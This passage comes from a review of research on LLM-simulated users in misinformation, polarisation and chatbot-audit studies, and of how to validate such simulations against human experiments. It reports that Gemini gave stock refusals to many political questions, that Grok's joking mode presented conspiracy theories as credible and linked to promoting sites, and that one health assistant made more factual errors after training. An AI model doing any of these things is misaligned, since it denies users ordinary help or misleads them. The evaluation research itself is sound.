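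When simulated agents share less than people do, a label also has less spread to prevent. In the earlier example, a label that cut sharing by a quarter would halve the story's expected total among people, from 5 to 2.5. Among agents half as likely to share the story, it would cut the total by only 14%, from 1.67 to 1.43. A platform relying on the simulation might wrongly reject the label as too weak.

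### Polarisation on a network of bots

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, asked whether changes to a platform's design could reduce polarisation. They gave 500 GPT-4o mini agents personas based on the American National Election Studies, with details such as party, ideology, religion and interests, and let them post, repost and follow each other for 10,000 steps.

The agents sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index:

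E–I = (ties across groups − ties within groups) / all ties

The average was −0.84, so about 8% of ties crossed party lines. The top 10% of users held 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11), but in one of the five runs the correlation was almost zero.

The researchers then tested six interventions, with five runs of each.

| Intervention | Followers of the most-followed user | Other results |
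|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' newest posts, not their most reposted | 56 | Partisan users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable effect on party segregation |
| Show more posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that a program rates as empathetic and reasoned | 168 | Ties across party lines rose to about 13%; partisan users lost influence |
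| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Agents followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems arise even "in the absence of recommendation algorithms", and may lie in the basic structure of social media. But their standard platform had a simple recommendation algorithm. Half of each ten-post feed came from strangers, and the feed rule favoured posts already reposted by others. The concentration of attention was therefore partly built into the platform, and it fell sharply when a chronological feed replaced that rule.

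The claim is better supported for party segregation, which did not decrease under the chronological feed. Something other than the ranking of posts must have caused it, but not necessarily the structure of social media. Each agent's instructions stated its politics, and language models tend to exaggerate how much politics determines a person's choices. In Michailidis and colleagues' simulated Twitter, such instructions caused much of the segregation, and removing politics from the public biographies had little effect. A fair test of the structural explanation would be to rerun the simulation with less partisan personas and see whether the segregation persisted. Larooij and Törnberg repeated the standard simulation with two other models and got the same broad patterns, but those models may exaggerate the influence of politics in the same way.

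This also undermines Larooij and Törnberg's reading of the six results as upper bounds. They reason that no real platform would apply the changes so drastically, so the real effects should be smaller. That is only true if people respond no more strongly than the agents do. If real partisans are more willing than the agents to follow someone from the other side, showing them more of the other side's posts could work better on a real platform than in the simulation. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point, not definitive conclusions.

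### Two checks against field experiments

Some simulations can be compared with a real experiment. On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million people. It showed some users a reminder to vote, and others the same reminder with the faces of friends who had voted. Only the version with friends increased turnout, and it also affected the friends of people who saw it.

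Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, recreated the Facebook voting experiment with 20,000 agents. They took demographic profiles from US census data, placed them at random on a real Twitter follower graph, and let the agents adjust whom they followed. The social message included the number of users who planned to vote and the names of up to six of them whom the agent followed. As on Facebook, it worked much better than the plain reminder.

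The direct effect in the simulation was 3.9 percentage points, ten times the 0.39 on Facebook. The indirect effect, through other users, was 1.7 points, about 0.4 times the direct one. On Facebook, the message produced about 280,000 votes indirectly and 60,000 directly, a ratio of 4.7. Those 280,000 votes amount to about 0.5% of the 61 million users, so the simulated indirect effect was larger in absolute terms. Kwok (2025), in *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*, describes the simulated network effect as much smaller than Facebook's, which is true only relative to the direct effect.

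The ratio still matters for policy. A team planning to correct a false rumour might conclude from such a simulation that it must reach nearly everyone directly, even though most of the benefit among real people could come through friends. Shirani and Bayati note that their agents had no offline relationships, had nothing to distract them from the message, and saw it for up to 30 days instead of one.

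The estimate of 1.7 points is also uncertain. Shirani and Bayati calculated it by subtracting the direct effect from the effect of showing everyone the message. But they measured the direct effect in runs that introduced the message gradually, so many agents had seen it for a shorter time, and some of the difference may come from shorter exposure rather than from friends. They also found that agents' voting intentions closely matched their votes, and they treat intentions as a reliable guide. The match was largely a product of the simulation's design, because the election-day prompt reminded each agent of its latest stated intention before asking whether it had voted.

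Li and colleagues compared their simulated news feeds with an experiment in which real YouTube users received more news recommendations. They divided the increase in news's share of engagement by the increase in its share of the feed. The result was 1.36 for the YouTube users, 1.33 for agents that received two extra news posts, and 1.11 for agents that received four.

The agents' score of 1.11 is closer to what random choice would produce than to the human figure, even though the two numbers look close. An agent that picked posts at random would score 1, because news would make up the same share of its engagement as of its feed. The comparison also leaves out the most effective intervention in the simulation, moving news to the top of the feed, for which Li and colleagues found no comparable human experiment. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the first three of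 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but language models can give extra weight to the beginning of a long prompt, so Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of this effect.

### Copying real users of X

Researchers can train a model on what particular users wrote instead of inventing users from survey profiles. For *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) collected political posts on X by national legislators and replies from ordinary users, in English and German. They gave a small Llama model examples of a user's past replies and asked it to write the next one, then compared it with a version fine-tuned on such replies.

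Fine-tuning raised the overlap in wording with the real replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.019 to 0.239 in English but only from 0.005 to 0.021 in German. A separate model that predicted whether a user would reply to a post scored 0.97 out of 1 in English and 0.70 in German. The English data had almost 100 times as many replies before filtering, so the gap may reflect the amount of data more than the language. Either way, validating the agents only in English would not have revealed how badly they did in German.

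Even the score of 0.97 may not be good enough for simulating a network. Half of the test posts were ones the user had replied to, whereas real users ignore nearly everything they see. If a user replies to 1 post in 100, the error rates in the English test would produce about 97 correctly predicted replies and 277 false ones over 10,000 posts. The simulated user would reply almost four times as often as the real one, and each extra reply could prompt others.

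Münker and colleagues kept only the most active users, because the others had written too little to learn from, so their results provide little evidence about people who mostly read. They recommend testing agents in the same setting as the planned simulation and reporting the scores alongside the simulation's findings. This is sensible advice, but Li and Ji's work on climate messages suggests that agents could imitate users well and still respond wrongly to an intervention.

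### Taking belief change away from the persona

In most of these simulations, the model that plays a persona also determines whether the persona changes its mind. Burmester's master's thesis, *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks* (2026), separates these roles in a simulation called PersuaRealSim. Language models still write the posts, but a separate model, the persuasion judge, scores how convincing each message is. The program then converts the score into a shift in the reader's stance.

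Burmester trained the judge on 46,846 threads from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that changed their mind. Its training data therefore records human decisions, and researchers can test the judge on other threads before using it in a network. A persona can no longer reject a false claim just because the underlying model can identify it as false.

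The simulation covered vaccination requirements and the phase-out of fossil fuels, with bots that used four styles of persuasion. Stances changed quickly at first and then converged. Bots that imitated scientific authority caused the largest and fastest shifts, while emotional bots did worse than the control conditions. Burmester cautions that computing costs limited the number of runs, which makes it hard to distinguish the styles' effects statistically.

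The results now depend on how people behave on r/ChangeMyView. Its users have asked others to challenge them and expect reasoned arguments, unlike someone who comes across a vaccine rumour while scrolling. Scientific-sounding bots may have won because the forum rewards that style, and an emotional appeal that fails there might work well on a frightened parent. The forum's marks record that a view changed but not by how much, so the size of each shift depends on a further calibration step. Researchers could test the judge by giving it the conversations from the chatbot experiment by Costello and colleagues and checking whether it predicts which participants came to believe a conspiracy theory more and which less.

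## Simulated users as tests of chatbots and recommendation systems

When researchers use a persona only to test a chatbot or a feed, the bias they build into it is one of the test conditions. If a chatbot ends up agreeing with a persona that believes a vaccine causes infertility, the chatbot has a fault even if no real person argues quite like the persona.

Researchers who test chatbots and recommendation systems with simulated users usually choose personas that seem likely to expose a fault, so these tests do not show how often real people encounter it.

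### Seven chatbots and a curious user

The simplest tests use scripted questions rather than a language model to play the user. For *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) wrote a fixed list of questions that a "casually curious" person might ask after hearing a conspiracy theory. To make the questions realistic, they drew on an earlier study in which believers had described their theories to a chatbot.

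In November 2024, researchers asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity, and two modes of Grok, the chatbot on X. Five of the theories were old, such as that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and four were new, such as that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton. Two researchers coded each answer for ten features, including whether it countered the theory with facts.

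Perplexity was the most consistent at countering conspiracy theories and pointing to reliable sources. Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, especially political ones. Grok's joking "Fun Mode" often presented conspiracy theories and established facts as equally credible, and it directed a user who asked about 9/11 to websites that promote the inside-job theory. The chatbots were largely non-committal about the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

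Some questions were leading, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", and others were neutral. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of their answers to leading questions and 73% of those to neutral ones. A researcher might have expected leading questions to draw more agreement, and the design allowed that result. The gap is small, though, and could reflect which theories each kind of question covered.

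Every chatbot received the same questions in the same words, so the comparison is fair for those questions. But 78% is a share of the questions the researchers wrote, and the share could be quite different for the questions people actually ask. Each conversation also ended after one answer, whereas a committed believer might argue for several rounds. FitzGerald and colleagues call the audit a snapshot, and companies have since replaced many of these models.

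### Accounts that browse X

A fixed list of questions can't test a feed that adapts to its user, so Morosini and colleagues had GPT-4o operate accounts on X. They took each persona's age, gender, race, education and location from US population data. They gave each persona one of the Pew Research Center's nine political types, with Pew's description of that group's views. They planned 1,120 accounts, but many failed X's verification checks and only 826 ran, typically for 12 days.

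Each account browsed X's algorithmic For You feed and its chronological Following feed in separate ten-minute sessions. For every post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The table shows how common four kinds of post were in the Following feed, and the relative change in the For You feed.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all personas | Change, left-leaning personas | Change, right-leaning personas |
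|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |

Toxic posts therefore rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. None of these categories measures misinformation, and a toxic post may be accurate.

The increase in right-leaning posts is hard to attribute to the personas. If the feed had given each persona more of what it liked, left-leaning personas would have seen more left-leaning posts, but they saw more right-leaning posts instead. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the increase could come from that wider pool as well as from the ranking.

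The result for toxic posts is less clear because the accounts behaved unusually. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6%, and followed only 13 authors between them while browsing. Few people open replies that often. If left-leaning personas often opened the replies to posts that would anger them, X may have counted this as interest and shown them more. Researchers could check for this by comparing how left- and right-leaning personas responded to toxic posts. Morosini and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's behavior may affect how much the feed amplifies each kind of post.

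Changing the age, gender or location that X could see had little effect on average. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimated effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The effects went in different directions, so they largely cancelled out.

The audit had eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, and three of the right-leaning ones belonged to the same Pew group. Fourteen personas are enough to show that the feed treats some accounts very differently, but too few to estimate what conservatives or liberals in general see.

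### An assistant trained on simulated patients

Realism matters more when developers train a system on simulated users, because the system learns whatever works on them. In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to correct health misinformation. At each turn, it could ask the user a question or give its final correction.

GPT-4o mini simulated the users. Each had one of three levels of health literacy (the ability to understand and judge health information) and one of three levels of commitment to a false claim: open, hesitant or strong. The prompt instructed low-literacy users to use short, everyday words, and strong believers to sound firm and sceptical of correction.

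The training taught the assistant to ask another question when

R_future − R_now > c × n

R_now is the quality of the answer the assistant could give immediately, R_future is the expected quality after another question, n is the number of questions it has already asked, and c is the penalty per question, usually 0.01. Suppose an immediate answer would score 0.60 and another question is expected to raise the score to 0.70. If the assistant has already asked three questions, it should ask another, because the gain of 0.10 exceeds the penalty of 3 × 0.01 = 0.03.

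Song and colleagues tested three small models on false claims from three datasets. A separate language model, given each user's profile, rated how well the answer suited the user, how clear its evidence was and how useful its advice was. After subtracting a penalty for asking questions, the trained models scored 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for untrained versions that always asked a fixed number of questions. The trained models also needed about 30% fewer turns. Neither the training nor the tests measured whether users believed the false claim less afterwards.

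Three doctoral students checked the simulated users by reading 100 conversations alongside the assigned profiles. On average, they gave the users 3.87 out of 5 for matching the assigned health literacy and belief commitment, and 4.64 for doing so consistently throughout the conversation. These scores show that GPT-4o mini mostly followed the profiles, but not that it resembled a patient, because the students didn't compare it with real patients. A real patient with low health literacy might agree politely without understanding, or feel embarrassed by the questions and leave. A simulated user that never did either could still get full marks.

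An assistant trained on such users can learn habits that fail with real people. In the earlier example, asking another question raised the score from 0.60 to 0.70. But if a fifth of real users leave when asked, never see the correction, and score zero, the average falls to 0.56, which is worse than the 0.60 from answering immediately. Testing the assistant on the same simulated users would not reveal the mistake, because they would keep answering its questions.

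Training can also neglect whatever the reward leaves out, and the reward here mainly depended on how well the answer suited the user. With Gemma as the base model, a fact-checking model found errors in 8% to 14% of the trained assistant's answers, compared with 1% to 3% for the version with a fixed number of questions. Most of the increase appeared in the first stage of training, when the model imitated high-scoring conversations. Song and colleagues conclude that better adaptation did not make answers less factually reliable, which fits the results for Llama but not for Gemma.

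The study has little human evidence on the assistant. Six people compared 50 pairs of finished answers without talking to either version, and preferred the trained assistant's answer 80% of the time. The only strong believer in health misinformation among them preferred the other version, finding it easier to read, less confrontational and less reliant on official authority. This conflicts with the simulations, in which strong believers were among the users who gained most from the training. One person's preference proves little, but it is the study's only evidence from a real strong believer.

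### Whether simulated users push back

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated and real users' reactions to the same chatbot messages. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Huang selected conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. GPT-6 Luna was given each conversation up to and including that response and generated the user's next message. A separate model labelled whether each real and simulated message disputed what the assistant had said, with no indication of which messages were simulated.

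In 1,777 conversations where both the real and the simulated user replied, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The simulated user, Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. Its reaction depended much more on whether the assistant was right, as the next table shows.

| Assistant's reply | Real users who pushed back | Luna's users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19.3% | 21.1% |
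| Incorrect challenge | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Correct endorsement | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Incorrect endorsement | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row is the most worrying for misinformation research. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant endorsed the argument. The real user then repeated it, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. When a chatbot endorses a false claim, a simulated user like this prompts it to reconsider, which most real users would not do. The first row is more reassuring, since Luna objected to correct challenges about as often as people did. Simulated users may therefore be more useful for testing how a chatbot handles resistance to a correction than what happens after it endorses a falsehood.

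These figures are somewhat uncertain. Huang had not planned the analysis of correctness, and a model from the same family as Luna decided which replies were correct. Luna also often answered a challenge with a phrase like "I meant...", which the labelling did not count as pushback. In about half of a sample of these replies, Luna was insisting on the original request. If a realistic share of them is counted as pushback, the difference between Luna and real users in how much a challenge raises pushback falls from 12 percentage points to between 5 and 8.

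Other models behaved differently. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, compared with 21.2% and 9.4% for the real users. Like them, it pushed back more often after challenges than after endorsements, but both of its rates were more than twice as high as theirs.

Showing Luna real users' replies from similar conversations did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. Huang also told it to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Pushback against incorrect endorsements fell from 57% to 41%, still far above the human level, while pushback against incorrect challenges hardly changed. None of these simulated users was deliberately given a bias, and explicitly telling a persona to believe a conspiracy theory might make it defend the theory more firmly.

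### Users that behave like assistants

Chatbot developers train their models to be helpful and to finish tasks, and the models often keep behaving this way when they play users. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, compared real students in maths tutoring sessions with students played by Qwen 3.5 9B. Real students showed a misunderstanding in 21.5% of their messages, compared with only 3.6% for the simulated students, even though the simulated students were prompted to act confused. The simulated students also asked clarifying questions in 75.1% of messages, about twice as often as the real students.

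Models are also poor at predicting when a user will give up. Jeong and colleagues showed them 735 real conversations, each ending when the user left after the eighth turn. GPT-5.4 predicted that the user would leave at some point in only 26% of the conversations, and it chose the right turn in 4%. In a misinformation test, a persona that stays too long may read a correction that a real believer would have left before seeing. It also gives the chatbot more chances to say something false, so the error could make the chatbot look better or worse.

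To reduce the assistant-like behaviour, Jeong and colleagues had the model reflect on the same conversations once as the user and once as the assistant. They measured the average difference in its activations between the two roles, then shifted the model towards the user's side, much as CoBRA does to set a bias. At the strongest setting, misunderstandings rose to 18.9% of messages, close to the rate for real students. But mistakes rose to 24.7%, compared with 9.7% for real students, and doubt also became far too common.

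The adjustment also made individual profiles less distinct. When a judge ranked conversations from four settings by how clearly they showed an assigned trait, the strongest setting came last in 38% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Making a persona more like users in general could therefore weaken the bias researchers gave it.

### When errors cancel between systems

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether a simulator's errors cancel out when researchers compare two systems, and whether agreement among several simulators shows that they are right. Six models answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with those of real respondents.

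Of the variation in error, 58% was common to all six models, so agreement among them would not reveal it. About two thirds of this shared variation was the same in every country and cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared one country with another. Still, where the data were clear enough to decide, 64% of the simulated differences between countries missed the real difference by more than ten percentage points.

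Zerhoudi studied errors that simulators share with one another, not errors they share with the chatbot being tested, and says researchers must check whether errors cancel out when they compare interactive systems. An invented example based on Huang's figures shows why they may not. Chatbot A endorses a false claim in 20% of conversations but withdraws the endorsement if the user objects. Chatbot B endorses it in 15% and never withdraws. Real users object to an incorrect endorsement 12% of the time, and simulated users 58% of the time. A's endorsement therefore stands in 17.6% of conversations with real users but 8.4% with simulated users, while B's stands in 15% with either group, so the simulation ranks the two chatbots in the wrong order.

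| Users | False endorsements that stand, chatbot A | False endorsements that stand, chatbot B | Better chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 17.6% | 15.0% | B |
| Simulated | 8.4% | 15.0% | A |

The simulation picks the wrong chatbot even though both faced the same simulated users, because their readiness to object helps only chatbot A.

If the simulator and the chatbot share errors, both may accept the same false claim, and the test will miss it. Using models from different companies should help but does not fully solve the problem, since Zerhoudi's six simulators came from four model families and still shared most of their error.

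### What such a test can establish

Despite all these problems, researchers can still establish that a failure exists if they can show what the chatbot said or the feed displayed. They can also resend the same messages without the persona. The claim that a chatbot is safe because no persona made it fail is much weaker. If a simulated user corrects its own false beliefs, the chatbot may never have a chance to leave one uncorrected.

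Comparisons are most reliable when both systems receive identical messages, as in the conspiracy audit, or when accounts with the same prompt differ only in the information available to the platform, as in the tests of age and location on X. They need more supporting evidence when the persona replies to each system, because its unrealistic reactions may help one system more than the other.

Researchers can't infer the rate of exposure to misinformation in a population from any of these tests. They would also need to know how common each belief is, how people word their questions, whether they object and when they leave. Researchers can get some of this information from records of real conversations, but not from a persona's profile.

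## What validation a policy decision needs

A health agency might use simulated users to find a confusing question in a draft survey, or to decide whether to pay for warning labels on false claims. If the simulation is wrong about the question, the first people to take the survey will probably reveal the mistake, but the agency may not discover a mistake about the labels until it has spent the money. The human evidence it needs therefore depends on what it wants to claim. The minimums in the table are based on where simulations have matched people and where they have failed.

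| Use | Example of a claim | Minimum human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out a questionnaire | Nearly everyone will give the same answer to question 7 | None for revising the draft; a small human pilot before the full survey |
| Showing that a mechanism is possible | If users were this partisan, a false story could outrun its correction | None for the "if" claim; data on how partisan users are before applying it to a platform |
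| Finding a fault in a system | This chatbot endorses a false claim about vaccines | None for the fault itself; records of real conversations to say how often it occurs |
| Ranking interventions | Label A works better than label B | Past experiments on similar interventions, in which the simulation ranked them better than a simple rule did; then a human trial of the top few |
| Estimating an effect size | Label A lowers belief by 4 points | A randomised experiment with label A on people from the target population |
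| Forecasting for a subgroup | Label A lowers belief by 4 points among rural pensioners | The same experiment, with enough rural pensioners to estimate their effect separately |

The first three uses need little human evidence because they don't yet say how real people behave.

### Questionnaires, rankings and subgroups

The best evidence on questionnaires comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026), which tested a model on answers it could not have memorised. The researchers simulated 1,271 people who had taken a 2025 survey of Baltimore residents. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's demographics and answers to 258 questions, and had it answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. They registered its predictions before the new survey began, which 1,161 residents took.

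The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers. It was even better at predicting which questions would separate city from county residents (0.88), but much worse at predicting how much the answers to each question would vary (0.31). A team needs to know that variation if it wants to drop questions that everyone answers alike.

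The simulation also failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08), partly because many concerned matters such as local businesses and open windows, on which the two groups barely differ. Even two random halves of the human sample agreed only weakly on which questions divided the groups most (0.35). Political rumours divide partisans far more, so researchers would need to repeat the test with such claims before relying on personas to pretest a misinformation survey. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study of disaster preparedness, sensibly uses simulated answers to inform the questionnaire's design but keeps them out of the final dataset.

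Ranking interventions is harder because the real differences are often small. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing experiments from a large online retailer, using 1,000 agents per experiment, each based on a real customer who had taken part. The simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time. But always guessing a positive effect would have been right 57% of the time, and rerunning the real experiments would have reproduced their direction only about 69% of the time. The simulator also leaned towards positive predictions, which raised its score without helping it tell good designs from bad ones. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulator could predict direction at all.

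Simulations can also find effects where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a comparison with 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose an agency uses simulation to screen 100 ideas for reducing belief in rumours, 10 of which work. At those rates, it would approve about 8 of the 10 effective ideas and 75 of the 90 ineffective ones. Only about one in ten approved ideas would work, which is no better than choosing at random.

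Subgroup forecasts need the most human data, which are often scarce. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), suspect that simulated answers are least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to survey. A modest human experiment won't supply enough data on these groups. Suppose 400 people rate a false claim from 0 to 100, half of them see it with a warning label, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 25. The margin of error for the label's effect is about 5 points. If only 40 of the participants are rural pensioners, the margin for that group is more than 15 points, so the experiment couldn't reliably detect a 4-point effect among them.

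### A test plan for engineered biases

Suppose a platform is choosing between a warning label and an accuracy reminder, and a research team plans to test both on personas with confirmation bias. The team should publish its full prompts, any training data and the exact version of the model, so that other researchers can delete a suspicious sentence from the prompts and rerun the simulation. The team should also report every run because, as Li and Tao warn, a few well-chosen transcripts can hide how much the results vary.

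The team should estimate the strength of the bias from human data, for example by asking a sample of the platform's users to rate how much they believe true and false headlines that favor each side, then measuring how much more they believe the ones that favor their own. The personas should reproduce the spread of this bias across users as well as its average. Suppose the survey puts the average bias at 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.30. In the earlier bias-setting example, the label did better only above 0.25. The range includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the simulation cannot settle the choice. The platform would then know that it needs either a better estimate of the bias or a direct test of the two interventions.

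The team then has to keep its calibration data separate from the held-out outcomes. The two should involve different claims as well as different people, unlike in the later study used to test BeliefSim. Nobody should adjust the personas after seeing how people responded to the label.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a useful way to choose test items, taken from work by Manning and Horton. Researchers list all the cases they want to draw conclusions about, then collect human answers for a random sample of them. They use one part of the sample to choose the best prompt and the other to measure its accuracy. For the platform, the list might be every claim users reported in one month. The measured accuracy then applies to the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the claims.

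Next, the team should run the personas with the bias at zero, reversed, and at several points across its plausible range. If the label works equally well at zero, its effect does not depend on the engineered bias. If reversing the bias changes nothing, as in the fake-news simulation that *The PIMMUR Principles* re-ran, the instruction may not have the effect its name suggests. The team should also reword the prompts, try a second model, and use negative control outcomes to look for user drift.

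Some of the test claims should date from after the model's training cutoff, and web search should be switched off, so that the model cannot recognise a famous hoax. However, a persona may then also lack background that real people have picked up from recent news. If a persona does badly only on new claims, the team could add a short, neutral account of the events to the prompt and test it again.

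Before collecting the human results, the team should register what would count as failure. It might decide that the simulation fails if it picks the wrong intervention, if its predicted effect falls outside the human experiment's margin of error, or if it does no better than a simple baseline. The team should also register the sample size, because a very small experiment has such a wide margin of error that almost any prediction would fall within it.

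A good baseline for effect sizes is the average effect of similar labels in earlier experiments, and a good baseline for individual answers is the most common answer among similar people. If a lookup table does as well as the personas, as it did in the survey comparison by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the platform has no reason to prefer the simulation.

### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

Even very accurate personas can give a badly wrong estimate if their errors are related to what the researchers are studying. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When researchers used its labels in a regression, the estimate was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

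Prediction-powered inference deals with this by using a human sample to measure the model's error and correct for it. For a treatment effect, the formula is

corrected effect = H − λ(Sₙ − S_N)

H is the effect in a randomised sample of n people. Sₙ is the effect among those people's simulated counterparts, and S_N is the effect in a much larger simulated sample of N. λ, usually between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the simulation.

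In an invented example, 20,000 personas show a 12-point drop in belief when a false claim carries a warning label. The team then runs the same experiment on 400 people. Belief drops by 3 points among the people and by 11 among the personas simulating them. With λ = 1, the corrected effect is 3 − (11 − 12) = 4 points. This is the same as subtracting 8 from 12, because the simulation overstated the drop by 8 points for the 400 people.

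The correction needs several conditions:

- The 400 people must come from the population that the platform cares about, and the 20,000 personas must have the same mix of characteristics, or the team must reweight them.
- The team must use the same model and prompt for both simulated samples.
- It must not have trained or tuned the personas on the answers of these 400 people. Otherwise the error will look smaller than it is.
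- The human sample must be large enough to estimate the error reliably.

Even when all these conditions hold, the method removes bias on average over many samples and cannot guarantee that any one estimate is right.

The better the simulated data predict differences between people in the same condition, the more precision they add. The table shows how many people a study without simulation would need for an equally precise estimate. It assumes a very large simulated sample and personas whose answers vary as much as people's.

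| Correlation between personas and people | Worth of 400 people plus personas, best λ | Worth of 400 people plus personas, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 417 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 533 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 784 | 667 |

When the correlation is zero, the best λ is also zero, and the corrected effect is just the human result. With λ = 1, the simulated data make the estimate less precise whenever the correlation is below 0.5. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of only 0.20 with their human counterparts. If the personas in the example were no better, the best λ would be about 0.2, the corrected effect would be 3.2, and the 20,000 personas would add as much precision as 17 extra people.

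Gains in practice have also been small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that one team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The simulated decisions were worth at most 1,275 more human decisions. Another team gained up to 14% on two large social surveys.

The human sample may still be well worth its cost. With the 5-point margin of error calculated earlier, a 3-point drop among 400 people is enough to reject the simulation's 12-point drop. But the true effect could still be zero, so the sample doesn't show that the label works, and moving the estimate from 3 to 4 points does not change that.

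### Carrying the correction over to a new intervention

The correction applies to the label that the 400 people saw. A platform would save more if it could learn from old experiments how personas' answers relate to people's, and use that to predict the effect of a new label. Persson and colleagues explain when this is justified, using the theory of surrogate endpoints from medicine. They treat the persona's answer as a surrogate for the person's, just as a medical trial might measure something quick, such as blood pressure, in place of the strokes that doctors want to prevent.

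The method starts with past experiments that have both human and simulated outcomes. From these, researchers estimate a calibration function:

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*]

Y is the person's outcome, Y* is the simulated outcome, X is the person's characteristics, and E means the average. Researchers then simulate the new intervention, convert every simulated outcome with μ, and subtract the average without the intervention from the average with it. If people's beliefs had moved a quarter of a point for every point their personas' beliefs moved, a simulated drop of 12 points would become a predicted human drop of 3 points.

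The result is correct only under two assumptions. The first, which the framework calls surrogacy, is that once researchers know a person's characteristics and the persona's answer, knowing whether the person saw the label doesn't help them predict that person's answer. This fails if the label annoys real readers, who then believe the claim out of defiance, but the personas' answers don't reflect that reaction. The second, comparability, is that the relationship between simulated and human answers stays the same. For example, a quarter of a point learned from health rumours may be wrong for election rumours.

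Researchers can partly test surrogacy on past experiments with human results. They fit μ on some of the data and check whether its average error on the rest is zero both with and without the intervention. If either average is clearly not zero, surrogacy fails or μ is badly fitted. Passing the test doesn't prove that surrogacy will hold for a new label, which may work in a way that no earlier one did. As Persson and colleagues point out, the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation could help most.

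They tried the method on 417 experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, each comparing a version of a headline that was a question with one that was not. GPT-4o mini predicted how often a typical Facebook user of the time would click on each headline. The table shows how much phrasing the headline as a question changed the click rate.

| Estimate | Change in click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
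|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Corrected with linear regression | −0.056 | 48% |
| Corrected with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Corrected with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Persson and colleagues say that the last two methods, which can fit curved relationships, close the gap. The remaining differences are no longer statistically significant, but about a third of the effect is still missing. The uncorrected model underestimated the effect, whereas GPT-4 overestimated effects in the survey experiments that Hewitt and colleagues studied. A team therefore cannot assume that shrinking every simulated effect by a standard amount will correct the error.

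Averaging several answers from the model also helps, because random variation in single answers pulls the corrected effect towards zero. In the linear version of the method, if the random variation is as large as the meaningful variation, using one answer per case recovers half the effect, while averaging ten recovers 91%.

Hut and Masoero tried a correction that needs no past experiments. They simulated customers' behaviour in the period before each experiment, compared it with what those customers had done, and used the difference to adjust the simulated outcomes. In 16 experiments, this made the squared error about 77 times smaller. However, most of the real effects were small, so a rule that always predicted no effect would also have had a small error. The adjustment mainly corrects exaggerated responses and can do little to show which of two designs is better.

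Since no correction can guarantee the result for a new intervention, the platform still has to decide how many people to test it on. Persson and colleagues describe the expected cost as

L(n) = nc + Nℓ × P(error > κ)

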